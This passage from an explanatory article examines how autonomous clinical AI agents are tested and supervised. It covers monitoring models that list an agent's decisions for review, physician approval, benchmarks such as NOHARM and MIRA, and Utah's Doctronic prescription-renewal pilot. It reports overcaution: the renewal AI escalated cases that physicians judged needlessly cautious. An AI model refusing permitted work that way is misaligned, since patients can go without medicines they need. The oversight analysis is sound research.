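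*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for agents that write software. Ordinary software, without calling a model, gives every message and tool result an identifier, groups them into units of a request, the agent's action and its response, and links related units. A monitoring model then reads the organised record and lists the decisions a user should verify, with links to the evidence.

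On records from 100 real coding sessions, Claude Sonnet 5's scores on three measures rose from 0.38–0.48 to 0.48–0.60 out of 1. Some other models improved less, and none of the eight scored above 0.61 on any of these measures, so such a list would still leave out many of the decisions that matter. The study tested whether models could find these decisions, but not whether people then judged them correctly.

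For our patient, a useful list might contain two items. The first is the agent's assumption that there was no penicillin allergy, with a link to the empty search and a note that the agent opened no letters. The second is its plan to discharge the patient without ruling out sepsis, with links to the latest blood pressure and to the tests it hadn't ordered. A doctor could check both in a minute or two.

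Links alone won't make that check reliable. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study had the cited text, with relevant sentences highlighted, and still accepted wrong answers. The researchers suggest testing displays that warn when retrieval was weak, distinguish sources that prove the answer from those that only cover the same subject, and require an explicit check before a physician changes an answer.

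### When reviewers lose practice

Clinicians who stop making a decision themselves may become worse at spotting errors in it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software can mark possible growths on the video. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Zhou (2025) reviews in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced such software. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the software was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

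Budzyń and a co-author, Marcin Romańczyk, said that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior", according to The Hospitalist. Zhou is more cautious. The patients before and after differed in sex and sedation use, and the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. Three months also seems a short time for doctors with an average of 28 years' experience to lose a skill, so they may instead have paid less attention when the software was off.

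A Japanese study followed 53 doctors over three years and 4,712 colonoscopies. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving even when they worked without AI, while those who started with low rates showed no significant change. That suggests less loss of skill than in Poland. But a letter about the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), reports that doctors found larger adenomas more often without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that the software draws attention to tiny growths and away from dangerous ones. Because the study did not assign patients at random, differences between the groups could also explain these results.

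Spotting growths on a video is very different from reviewing an agent's orders, so these studies show only that the risk is plausible. In Poland, the detection rate fell by about a fifth. If our reviewers' detection rate fell by the same proportion, *d* would drop from 60% to 47%, and they would miss about 263 errors instead of 200. A hospital could have clinicians decide some cases without the agent, which would keep them in practice and reveal any decline.

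### Should a clinician approve every consequential act?

The American Medical Association (AMA) and the American College of Physicians hold that AI should support physicians' decisions and not replace them. *Beyond autonomy* similarly argues that medicine needs AI teammates, not AI doctors. But in a framework published in August 2026, the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society say the aim is "not to preserve every task physicians perform today", as the Advisory Board (2026) reports.

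In a JAMA essay the same month, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors took the other side. They argue that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, adding a physician to correct its errors is likely to make care worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises their evidence, including a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 in medicine. It found that combining humans and AI lowered performance on tasks where AI alone was better. The essay attributes the drop to experts' habit of overriding good advice and to loss of skill. One co-author runs Curai Health, a health AI company, and another has invested in it and in OpenAI.

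On average accuracy, the physician studies mostly fit the essay's claim.

| Study | Physicians alone | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | 71% | 83% | about 86% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% |
| Huang and colleagues, five junior specialists | 35% | 48% to 56% | 57% |

Physicians did better with AI in all three studies, but no group in the table did better than the AI alone. The gap in Everett and colleagues' trial could be due to chance. The six physicians who saw PULSE's output from the start scored between 45% and 62%, so some individuals beat PULSE's 57%. A meta-analysis by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, also found that physicians with AI did not consistently beat AI alone. Nor did they save time overall, though only three studies measured this and the estimate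 is very imprecise.

Approval may still improve safety, because the scores in these studies measure accuracy, not harm. Suppose reviewers correct 300 errors and introduce 190. If most of the corrected errors would have sent septic patients home, and most of the introduced ones make antibiotic courses too long, approval prevents far more harm than the net gain of 110 suggests. The reverse is also possible, and hardly anyone has measured which is true. The physicians also saw only the written case that the AI received. A doctor at the bedside can see that the 68-year-old is confused, or ask about penicillin, and may catch errors that nobody could find in the record. Emanuel and colleagues concede that most of their evidence comes from simulations.

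The case for requiring physicians to approve every AI decision is also weak. AMIE's reviewers rarely improved a diagnosis, and the specialists who saw PULSE's output after making their own diagnosis missed nearly all of its errors. Requiring a signature can delay treatment for sepsis and could slow care that depends on frequent small changes. In a 2023 trial that the JAMA essay cites, patients with diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care with ordinary appointments. The trial shows what faster adjustment can achieve, but it doesn't show how much time physician approval would add because it didn't test the same AI with approval.

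The evidence best supports requiring approval where an error would quickly do severe harm and the reviewer can learn something the agent doesn't know. For our patient, those decisions are which antibiotic to choose after an unclear penicillin reaction and whether to send them home. For the length of the course, a random audit is probably enough. A hospital that wants to drop approval for a type of decision can test this while approval is still required. It records what the agent proposed and what the reviewer changed, then has independent clinicians judge a random sample of changed and unchanged decisions without knowing which is which. If the changes prevent little serious harm, or cause as much as they prevent, the reviewers' time is better spent on other cases.

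## Testing clinical agents, from simulations to patients

A hospital can compare an agent's proposals with the changes reviewers make to them only once the agent is working with real patients. Before that, developers rely on cheaper and safer tests. The table lists the main kinds, starting with those furthest from real care.

| Test | What happens | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
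| Exam questions | A model answers written questions | Medical knowledge | Whether it would have collected the facts itself |
| Simulated encounters | The agent questions an actor or a program | History-taking and choice of tests | How real patients talk and behave |
| Past records | The agent works through real cases with known outcomes | Agreement with what doctors found and did | What would have followed a different decision |
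| Silent running | The agent processes current patients, but nobody uses its output | Performance on today's patients and data | The effects of its actions |
| Supervised use | Patients use the agent while a clinician can step in | Practical problems and obvious dangers | What happens without the supervisor |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides which patients get the agent | Whether patients do better or worse | Rare harms, unless the trial is huge |

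Exam questions supply the relevant facts, so an agent that passes every licensing exam might still fail to ask a patient about a penicillin allergy. *Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases* adds that most exam-style tests score each question separately, whereas a doctor has to make a series of connected decisions.

### Scoring harm as well as accuracy

Written tests can measure how dangerous a wrong answer would be, as the NOHARM benchmark from *First, do NOHARM* does. It lists 4,249 plausible actions, such as ordering a urine test or starting a particular drug, for 100 basic cases from electronic consultations at Stanford. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9.

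A rating of 7 or more means a doctor should take the action, so leaving it out is a harmful omission. A rating of 3 or less means taking the action is harmful. The harm is severe at ratings of 1 and 9, moderate at 2 and 8, and mild at 3 and 7. An error counted as severe only if all the raters agreed.

For our patient, the raters might give a 9 to checking for sepsis and a 1 to prescribing co-amoxiclav. A system that recommends a suitable antibiotic but never mentions sepsis would then have made one severe error, even though it would pass a test of drug choice alone.

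The worst of the 24 systems had the 24.6% rate of potentially severe harm mentioned earlier, and the best had 2.9%. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was safer than no advice. The four clinical tools that search documents had the lowest error rates. The researchers also made ten variants of each case by changing details that should not affect the advice, and every model did worse on these variants.

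These figures describe what could happen if someone followed the advice exactly. The grading software often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. A doctor reading the advice would fill some of these gaps. Strict scoring is therefore more appropriate for autonomous agents, which have no doctor to do this, than for assistants.

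The researchers also ran a randomised study in which 101 physicians wrote treatment plans with and without AI. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the physicians' plans, but these still scored below the plans of many AI systems working alone. Physicians who used the model exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it per case and often left its good recommendations out of their plans.

*IatroBench* (2026) scored harm from actions and omissions separately for six models, and all six averaged more harm from omissions. GPT-5.2 scored 0.09 for actions and 1.13 for omissions, while Claude Opus scored 0.16 and 0.79. GPT-5.2 therefore looks safer than Opus only if evaluators ignore omissions. However, Opus was also the main grader, and it had the lowest omission score of the six.

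### Simulated patients

In a simulated encounter, the agent has to find the facts itself. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Google's AMIE that plans treatment over several visits. Actors played patients in 100 scenarios, each with three visits by text chat. AMIE and one of 21 primary care physicians treated each patient separately. Between visits, the scenario supplied new symptoms, test results and responses to treatment.

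Specialists who did not know who wrote each plan judged AMIE's overall plan appropriate in 95%, 96% and 98% of scenarios at the three visits, compared with 72%, 80% and 81% for the physicians. The largest gap was in how precisely the plans specified treatment. At the third visit, 98% of AMIE's plans and 89% of the physicians' were free of significant errors.

The physicians were at some disadvantage because they worked in Canada and India and the scenarios followed British guidelines, which the physicians could look up. The task was easier for both AMIE and the physicians because the scenarios had definite answers and little earlier history to search, and the visits were only a day or two apart. AMIE was far from reliable on a separate set of difficult questions about medicines. Even with drug references available, it answered 73.8% of the easier questions and 57.9% of the harder ones correctly,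 compared with 67.4% and 47.8% for physicians. Liévin and colleagues state that AMIE is not ready for clinical care.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* describes a different kind of simulation, used to test Microsoft's MAI-DxO. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into step-by-step diagnostic exercises. The system starts with a short summary, and a second model, the gatekeeper, reveals other findings only when the system asks for them. MAI-DxO imitates a panel of physicians who propose diagnoses and choose the next question or test. The benchmark adds up the cost of visits and tests.

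Science published the peer-reviewed study of MAI-DxO, Microsoft's diagnostic tool, in October 2026. MAI-DxO solved 83% of the cases. Physicians solved 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and internet searches, according to 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news report. On a separate set of emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that results depended heavily on the underlying model and that the system's gains were limited in emergencies.

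The physicians were generalists, and 박 cites a criticism from TechCrunch that specialists or teams would normally handle such cases. The choice of cases is a bigger problem for judging an autonomous agent. The 304 diagnostic puzzles can't show how often the system would suspect a rare disease in someone with a common one, which is what most patients have. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients.

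*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* goes further and calls the conclusions of such comparisons scientifically invalid. It argues that physicians are at a disadvantage in text-only tests because they can't see or examine anyone. This is a good reason to doubt that AI diagnoses better than doctors in general, but a weaker reason to doubt that an agent can handle the written part of a case, which these tests measure directly.

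### MIRA and 574 emergency cases

Simulations become more realistic when the cases come from hospital records. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, *Nature*, June 2026) tested an agent called MIRA in simulations based on 574 emergency cases from a Boston hospital, covering eight conditions. MIRA ran on GPT-4o and used o1 for planning, both OpenAI models that are now old.

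A second model played the patient and answered only from the documented history. MIRA could request examination findings, blood tests, cultures and scans, and the software returned what the hospital had recorded at the time. MIRA then made a diagnosis, prescribed drugs, scheduled procedures and admitted the patient, all inside a simulated health record.

MIRA diagnosed 88.9% of the 574 cases correctly, but its accuracy varied by condition: 98.6% for appendicitis, 92.3% for pancreatitis, 77.6% for urinary tract infections and 72.4% for pneumonia. More than a quarter of the cases were appendicitis, so the average would be different in a hospital with a different mix of patients. Our 68-year-old has a kind of infection that MIRA diagnosed less accurately.

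Two groups of physicians worked through 311 of the cases with the same simulated patient and tools. MIRA was right in 87.8% of them, a group of four board-certified physicians in 78.1%, and a group of four residents and two board-certified physicians in 71.1%. Both groups also found pneumonia and urinary tract infections comparatively difficult.

MIRA requested 51.1% of the blood tests in the hospital's records, compared with 28.3% for the board-certified physicians. A referee objected that an agent may score higher by ordering more tests, which costs money and can lead to unnecessary follow-up. Ferber and colleagues replied that the extra tests were cheap blood tests and that MIRA ordered slightly fewer scans than the physicians.

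The safety results are encouraging but cover few patients. A physician checked MIRA's orders for 56 patients and found no serious drug interactions, no doses unsuitable for patients with weak kidneys, no conflicts with allergies, no drug combinations that could disturb heart rhythm and no unsafe opioid prescriptions. Three patients had overlapping prescriptions, which the physician considered clinically reasonable. But 11 of the 468 prescriptions had the wrong numerical dose and 15 had the wrong route, such as a tablet instead of an injection.

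The checker could also rate an order "likely safe" if no available information contradicted it. Co-amoxiclav could have received that rating if the 68-year-old's allergy list was empty and the letter about the collapse was missing from the test data.

Ferber and colleagues tested admission decisions separately, by running a modified version of MIRA on 80 constructed cases of pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung. The modified version admitted all 38 patients who needed a hospital bed and 9 of the 42 who did not.

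In another test, the researchers changed one feature of the simulated patient at a time, including sex, language and anxiety. Changing the sex lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points (confidence interval 2.5 to 17.5). The drop was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for testing six changes, and they describe performance as stable. However, 80 cases per change are too few to rule out a large drop.

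### What the referees objected to

Several objections in the MIRA paper's *Peer Review File* apply to most tests of this kind. One referee called the simulated patient "a perfect historian". Its answers came from discharge summaries, which doctors write after they know what was wrong, so the symptoms are already in a logical order.

Ferber and colleagues checked 933 conversations and found none in which the simulated patient gave away the diagnosis. The simulated patient also answered reworded questions consistently 99.4% of the time. These checks show that the simulation worked as designed, but real patients forget things and contradict themselves, so this level of consistency is unrealistic.

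Another referee objected that the researchers had removed patients with ambiguous diagnoses. Ferber and colleagues explain that the 26 cases they dropped in the final review lacked essential information, such as a chest scan for suspected pneumonia. But an earlier step had kept only patients whose emergency diagnosis matched their discharge diagnosis. That step removed patients whom emergency doctors had misdiagnosed, and an agent's judgement would matter most for those patients.

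The records also limit what the agent can learn, because the software returned no result if MIRA requested a test that the original doctors had not ordered. For example, an agent that suspected an infected kidney blocked by a stone could request the right scan and get no result.

### Doubtful labels, AI judges and leaked cases

The value of a score depends on the quality of the reference answers. In the first version of the MIRA paper, the agent matched 94.6% of the medicines patients already took, while physicians matched 5.1%. The physicians had often written "continue home meds", which is normal practice, but the scoring counted this as no match. After the researchers gave credit for the phrase, the board-certified physicians still differed from the hospital's records in 11.5% of decisions. A referee pointed out that some of these differences may be equally good choices.

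The diagnoses themselves seem more dependable. An independent physician reviewed 90 of the cases and agreed with the recorded diagnosis in every one. But in a blinded review of other Boston cases, Zhang and colleagues found valid diagnoses that had been marked wrong under the labels. If 4% of a test's labels are wrong, an agent that is always right scores only 96%, so the test can't confirm 99% accuracy unless someone examines the apparent errors by hand.

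Researchers increasingly use language models to grade answers because physicians can't grade thousands of them. In the MIRA study, GPT-4o graded an agent that also ran on GPT-4o, and a peer reviewer warned that the model might give higher scores to answers in its own style. Physicians then checked the model's grades on each type of task. They agreed closely with the grades and found no bias towards the agent.

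NOHARM compared its AI grader with three physicians on 1,410 judgements. It measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. The AI grader's average kappa with the physicians was 0.80, slightly higher than the physicians' 0.78 with each other. OpenAI's models also received the strongest ratings from other companies' graders, so bias in one company's grader is unlikely to explain their lead.

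As with a supervisory agent, good overall agreement can hide a judge's errors on rare events. If 10 of 1,000 answers are dangerous, a judge that catches 9 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones will report about 19, nearly double the true number. *No-Harm-Jury* proposes scoring harm with a jury of several models, which should reduce the mistakes of individual models but not those they all share.

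Test cases can also leak into a model's training data. MIRA's cases come from MIMIC-IV, a database that any registered researcher can use, and the paper notes that its results may therefore be an upper limit. MAI-DxO's main test used published cases, which could also have leaked if they appeared before the model's training ended.

NOHARM keeps part of its benchmark private and tested whether this would reveal memorisation. It gave one model the public cases in its input and further trained another on them. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the systems NOHARM evaluated showed that pattern.

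### The first studies with patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with real patients at a primary care clinic in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients with urgent but non-emergency complaints chatted with AMIE up to five days before their appointment. AMIE took a history and presented possible diagnoses. The patient's clinician received the transcript and a summary. Of the 100 patients, 98 kept their appointments.

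A supervising physician watched every chat live by video call and had to stop it if the patient was at risk of harming themselves or others, became very distressed by the AI, could come to clinical harm, or asked to stop. No chat met these criteria. The supervisor added or corrected something three times, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when the patient should seek emergency care, and once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming.

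Eight weeks later, three physicians read each patient's chart and decided on the final diagnosis.

| Where the final diagnosis appeared in AMIE's list | Patients (of 98) |
|---|---|
| First | 55 (56%) |
| Among the first three | 73 (about 75%) |
| Among the first seven | 88 (90%) |

The headline figure of 90% is useful for a clinician who wants a list of diagnoses to consider. An agent that treats patients alone has to act on one diagnosis, or a few at most, so the 56% figure is more relevant to it.

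Even these figures may overstate AMIE's accuracy. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on the judgement of clinicians who had access to AMIE's list. If the list influenced them, AMIE was scored partly against its own suggestions. Its accuracy was somewhat higher for these 52 patients than for the 46 whose diagnosis a test had confirmed.

The study also included a form of silent running, in which AMIE wrote treatment plans that the researchers stored without showing them to patients or clinicians. Physicians later compared these plans with the clinicians' own without knowing which was which. They found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and better value for money. The clinicians had met the patients and could read AMIE's transcripts beforehand, so the comparison doesn't show how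 AMIE or the clinicians would do alone.

The study could easily have missed some kinds of harm. AMIE prescribed nothing, a supervisor corrected its mistakes straight after the chat, and nearly every patient then saw a clinician. The researchers excluded emergencies, pregnancies, mental health complaints and people who could take part only by phone. The study also had no comparison group. In two further chats, the patient wanted help with an excluded problem that the booking hadn't mentioned. An agent working alone would have to notice such problems itself.

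AI Consult, which OpenAI and Penda Health developed for primary care in Kenya, is further along in that clinicians use it in live practice. Ferber and colleagues describe it as a non-autonomous safety net that gives suggestions during normal work. The clinician decides what to do with each one. A study of such a tool can show whether it helps clinicians, but a good result could depend on their ability to ignore bad suggestions, and an autonomous agent's patients would not have that protection.

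Only a randomized trial can separate an agent's effect from differences between patients who use it and those who don't. Google and the healthcare provider Included Health have announced such a trial in Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, and the ADVOCATE programme plans one for heart failure.

### How much a clean record proves

AMIE's 100 chats without a safety stop sound reassuring, but the number is small. Suppose the true chance of a serious event is *p* per case. The chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

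(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to the studies above and to two larger, hypothetical ones.

| Clean record | Cases | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|
| MIRA: no missed admission | 38 | 7.9% |
| MIRA: no conflict between drug and allergy | 56 | 5.4% |
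| AMIE: no safety stop | 100 | 3% |
| Hypothetical study | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Hypothetical study | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The clinic had 1,452 urgent care visits during the AMIE study. If all of those patients had used AMIE, a 3% rate of safety stops would mean about 44 stops, and the study can't rule that out. The rule of three is slightly stricter than the formula Qiu and colleagues used for deferral. It needs 300 cases without an error to support an error rate limit of 1%, while their formula needs 268.

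Even a safe agent may have an event during testing. If its true rate is 1 in 2,000, half the limit of 1 in 1,000, the chance of no events in 3,000 cases is only 22%. One event does not prove the agent unsafe, but it raises the highest plausible rate to about 4.7/*n*, so the study needs about 4,700 cases to support the same claim.

The rule also holds only if someone notices every event. If supervisors notice 60% of them, the limit rises from 3/*n* to 5/*n*, or 5% for AMIE's 100 chats. The limit applies only to patients like those in the test. Three thousand appendicitis cases without an event provide almost no evidence about the risk in sepsis, and running 300 cases ten times each is not equivalent to testing 3,000 patients.

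Comparing two groups takes far more patients. Suppose usual care seriously harms 1 patient in 1,000 and the agent harms 2 in 1,000. A trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level. Most trials will therefore measure more common outcomes, such as hospital admissions, and hospitals will have to keep counting rare harms after they introduce the agent.

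### New versions and new hospitals

After 50 chats in the AMIE study, the system had become too slow, so the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. They expected little loss of quality, and they may have been right. But the clean record covers only 50 chats with each model, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 6% for each, compared with 3% for all 100 chats combined.

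A new model can also change which parts of a system are useful. The software around AMIE's dialogue model substantially improved history-taking with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Liévin and colleagues found little or no improvement from the software in automated simulations with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A safeguard tested with one model may not work as well with the next, even if the new model is better overall.

How people access a model may also affect its performance. NOHARM tested some products both through a direct software connection and by hand, as a user would. All of these products did worse when tested by hand, although the two tests were run at different times. Evaluators should test the version that patients or clinicians will use.

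Much of the evidence also comes from one institution. MIRA's cases, the AMIE clinic study and Microsoft's hospital study of MAI-DxO all involve Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. MIRA's records date from 2008 to 2019, and treatment has changed since. Another hospital may have different laboratory systems, resistant bacteria and note-taking habits, so it should first run the agent on its own patients without using the output in their care.

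To retest an agent after an update, a hospital can run the old and new versions on a stored set of past cases and ask clinicians to review only the cases in which the decisions differ, which might be 150 of 3,000. Since an agent's decisions can vary between identical runs, the hospital should run each version several times to see which differences come from the update. It also needs some fresh cases, in case the developer has tuned the agent to the old ones. If the new version asks a question that nobody asked the patient at the time, the stored record contains no answer, and only a test with live patients can show what the agent would have done next.

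## Autonomous systems already allowed to act

Regulators let some medical AI systems act without a clinician checking each result. The oldest of these systems read a single kind of image and do not use language models. Utah has gone further by authorising a chatbot to renew prescriptions, although a physician must approve every renewal in the pilot's first phase.

### Eyes, chests and skin

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness, so people with diabetes need regular eye checks. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, lets an ordinary clinic do these checks without an eye specialist. Staff photograph both eyes, and the software either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another test in 12 months. The FDA authorised it in April 2018.

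The main evidence, published by Abràmoff and colleagues in 2018, was a trial of 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. They set targets in advance of 85% for sensitivity, the share of patients with more than mild disease that the software detects, and 82.5% for specificity, the share of other patients that it clears. A separate reading centre established the correct diagnoses from more detailed photographs and scans. The software detected 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild disease, or 87%, and cleared about 90% of the others. The confidence interval for sensitivity went down to about 82%, so the true figure could be below the target.

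The other 25 patients with the disease would have waited a year for their next test. That delay is tolerable because diabetic eye disease usually worsens slowly and the next test offers another chance to find it. An agent that sent one in eight septic patients home would be far too dangerous.

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reports a chest X-ray by itself only if it rates the image as normal with high confidence. Plesner and colleagues (2023) ran it on past X-rays from 1,529 patients in Denmark, of which 1,100 were abnormal. It would have cleared 120 of the 429 normal images and 10 of the abnormal ones. Its sensitivity for abnormal X-rays was therefore 99.1%, but 1 in 13 of the X-rays it cleared was abnormal, and radiologists would still have had to read more than 90% of the images.

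In Britain, Skin Analytics offers DERM, which assesses close-up photographs of lesions from patients with suspected skin cancer. Used autonomously, it can clear a harmless-looking lesion without a dermatologist. Phillips and colleagues (2019) tested an early version on melanoma, the most dangerous common skin cancer. On iPhone photographs of lesions that doctors had biopsied, it had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.78 for specialists. In 2025 NICE recommended DERM for use in the health service while researchers collect more evidence. Evidence is limited for black and brown skin.

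| | LumineticsCore | ChestLink | DERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision it makes alone | Refer now or retest in a year | Report an X-ray as normal | Clear a lesion as harmless |
| Preset bar | 85% sensitivity, 82.5% specificity | No public pass mark from the regulator | No public pass mark from the regulator |
| Images it can't assess | Staff retake them, dilate the pupils or refer the patient | A radiologist reads them | A dermatologist assesses the lesion |
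| Status | FDA authorisation since 2018 | European certification since 2022 | Conditional NICE recommendation since 2025 |

Setting a performance standard is much easier for these devices than for an agent treating the 68-year-old with the kidney infection. Each device answers one question from one type of image, and experts can establish the right answer separately, from better images or a biopsy. Each result also leads to a fixed next step, so regulators can estimate the harm from a missed case and from a false alarm. The eye trial tested essentially the same decision on 900 people, whereas an emergency agent treating 900 patients would make thousands of different decisions, some without a single right answer.

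### A chatbot that renews prescriptions

Prescription renewal falls between these two extremes. Another clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, but someone has to judge whether the drug is still right.

Utah is testing this through a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which the state suspends particular rules for one company for a limited time. The company, Doctronic, opened its prescription renewal service in January 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a patient confirms that they live in Utah, picks a medicine from a list of about 190, answers some questions and pays $4. The list includes drugs for blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression.

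The AI can only extend an existing prescription, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance, and the company also excluded all injectable drugs. In every phase, the system must ask about side effects, allergies, other medicines and whether the drug is working. It must pass complex or contradictory cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any time.

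The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the legal relief. The state's licensing division agrees not to take action over renewals by an unlicensed system, or against the physicians whose names appear on them. It also waives the usual telehealth duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. Patients keep their right to sue. Each month, Doctronic must report how many renewals the AI accepted and refused and how often physicians agreed.

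Doctronic's proposal offered little direct evidence that its AI could do this job. It cited a study, co-written by the company's two founders, of 500 urgent-care telehealth consultations. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of consultations, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from recognizing that an existing prescription no longer suits a patient.

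### What 250 renewals can show

The pilot has three phases. In the first, a physician must approve each renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, the AI can send renewals directly and physicians check them afterwards. In the third, physicians check only a random sample.

The state has tightened the rule for leaving phase one. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot would originally have advanced after 250 renewals in total, an average of 1.3 per medicine. Now each group of medicines needs 250 renewals of its own, and the office must approve the move. The state also removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a sedative in some headache medicines, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms but can also cause dangerous ones.

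Accounts of the second phase differ. Nonalgorithmic reports that physicians will review the next 1,000 requests in each group, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a check of 10% of cases. The difference greatly affects what the phase can show. The table applies the rule of three to runs of different lengths in which reviewers find no errors.

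| Renewals reviewed without a serious error | Number | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|
| Phase one, one group of medicines | 250 | 1.2% |
| Phase two, if physicians review all 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Phase two, if they review 10% of 1,000 | 100 | 3% |
| One medicine with a tenth of its group's first 250 | 25 | 12% |

A first phase with no serious errors would therefore still be compatible with a rate of 120 in every 10,000 renewals. The second phase's 10% sample would add 100 cases to the first 250, lowering the limit only to about 0.9%. The last row matters because drugs in the same group can have different dangers, and a group's clean record may come mostly from its safest and most popular drugs.

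These limits are too low if the reviewers lack the facts needed to spot an error. Levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, and sacubitril-valsartan, a heart failure drug, require blood tests for safe use. In a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article quoted by Nonalgorithmic, Jaiswal and colleagues note that public documents do not show that the system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they write. A patient whose kidney function has declined since the last visit might answer every question truthfully and still get a renewal that a blood test would have stopped.

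### The first results

In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician, for instance because the patient needed new laboratory work. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. A second physician then reviewed those, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found renewal appropriate. For 1,000 requests, these percentages give the following numbers.

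| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | **720** |
| First physician agreed | 655 |
| First physician wanted more information, second found renewal appropriate | 43 |
| Neither physician found renewal appropriate on the information available | 22 |
| **AI escalated to a physician** | **280** |
| Physician agreed with the escalation | 193 |
| Physician judged it overly cautious | 87 |

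The 91% is the better guide to how the AI would do alone. The second physician saw only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI, so this step could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The 43 overturned objections suggest that doctors often disagree about renewals, so second physicians would probably have questioned some of the 655 renewals that the first had accepted if they had checked those too.

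All the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, who had an interest in the pilot's success. They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could notice a missing laboratory result but not a fainting spell the patient forgot to mention. The figures measure agreement between the AI and physicians, not patient outcomes.

The 87 cautious escalations could also harm patients, because someone who can't get a renewal may stop taking a drug they need. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. But the state office calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, in a comment reproduced in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

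Tuning would also weaken the evidence collected so far, because the newly approved cases would be the ones the old version classed as doubtful. Michelle Mello of Stanford raises a related worry about "scope creep", in which a company substantially changes an accepted product without facing the original level of scrutiny again.

### Newer figures and the state's own review

Reporters from the Utah Investigative Journalism Project later obtained figures that Doctronic had sent to the state, and the radio station KUER published them in October. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, patients made 2,317 renewal requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. That is at most 26%, whereas in the first results the AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The two percentages may measure different things, since a request can also fail because the patient gives up or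 can't verify the original prescription.

Reviewers flagged 13 renewals for safety concerns, and in each case both physicians disagreed with the AI. If all 13 were among the completed requests, they made up more than 2% of them. The flags don't necessarily mean that patients were harmed, and Doctronic reports no adverse events. But all the limits in the earlier table assume that no serious errors occurred, and some of the 13 cases may have been serious enough to violate that assumption.

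The pilot also appears to be far from autonomy, as it was still in phase one after about seven months. If the fewer than 600 completed requests are the renewals that count towards the threshold of 250, at most two groups of medicines can have reached it by the end of September. So far, the public evidence is mainly about an AI that drafts renewals for physicians to approve.

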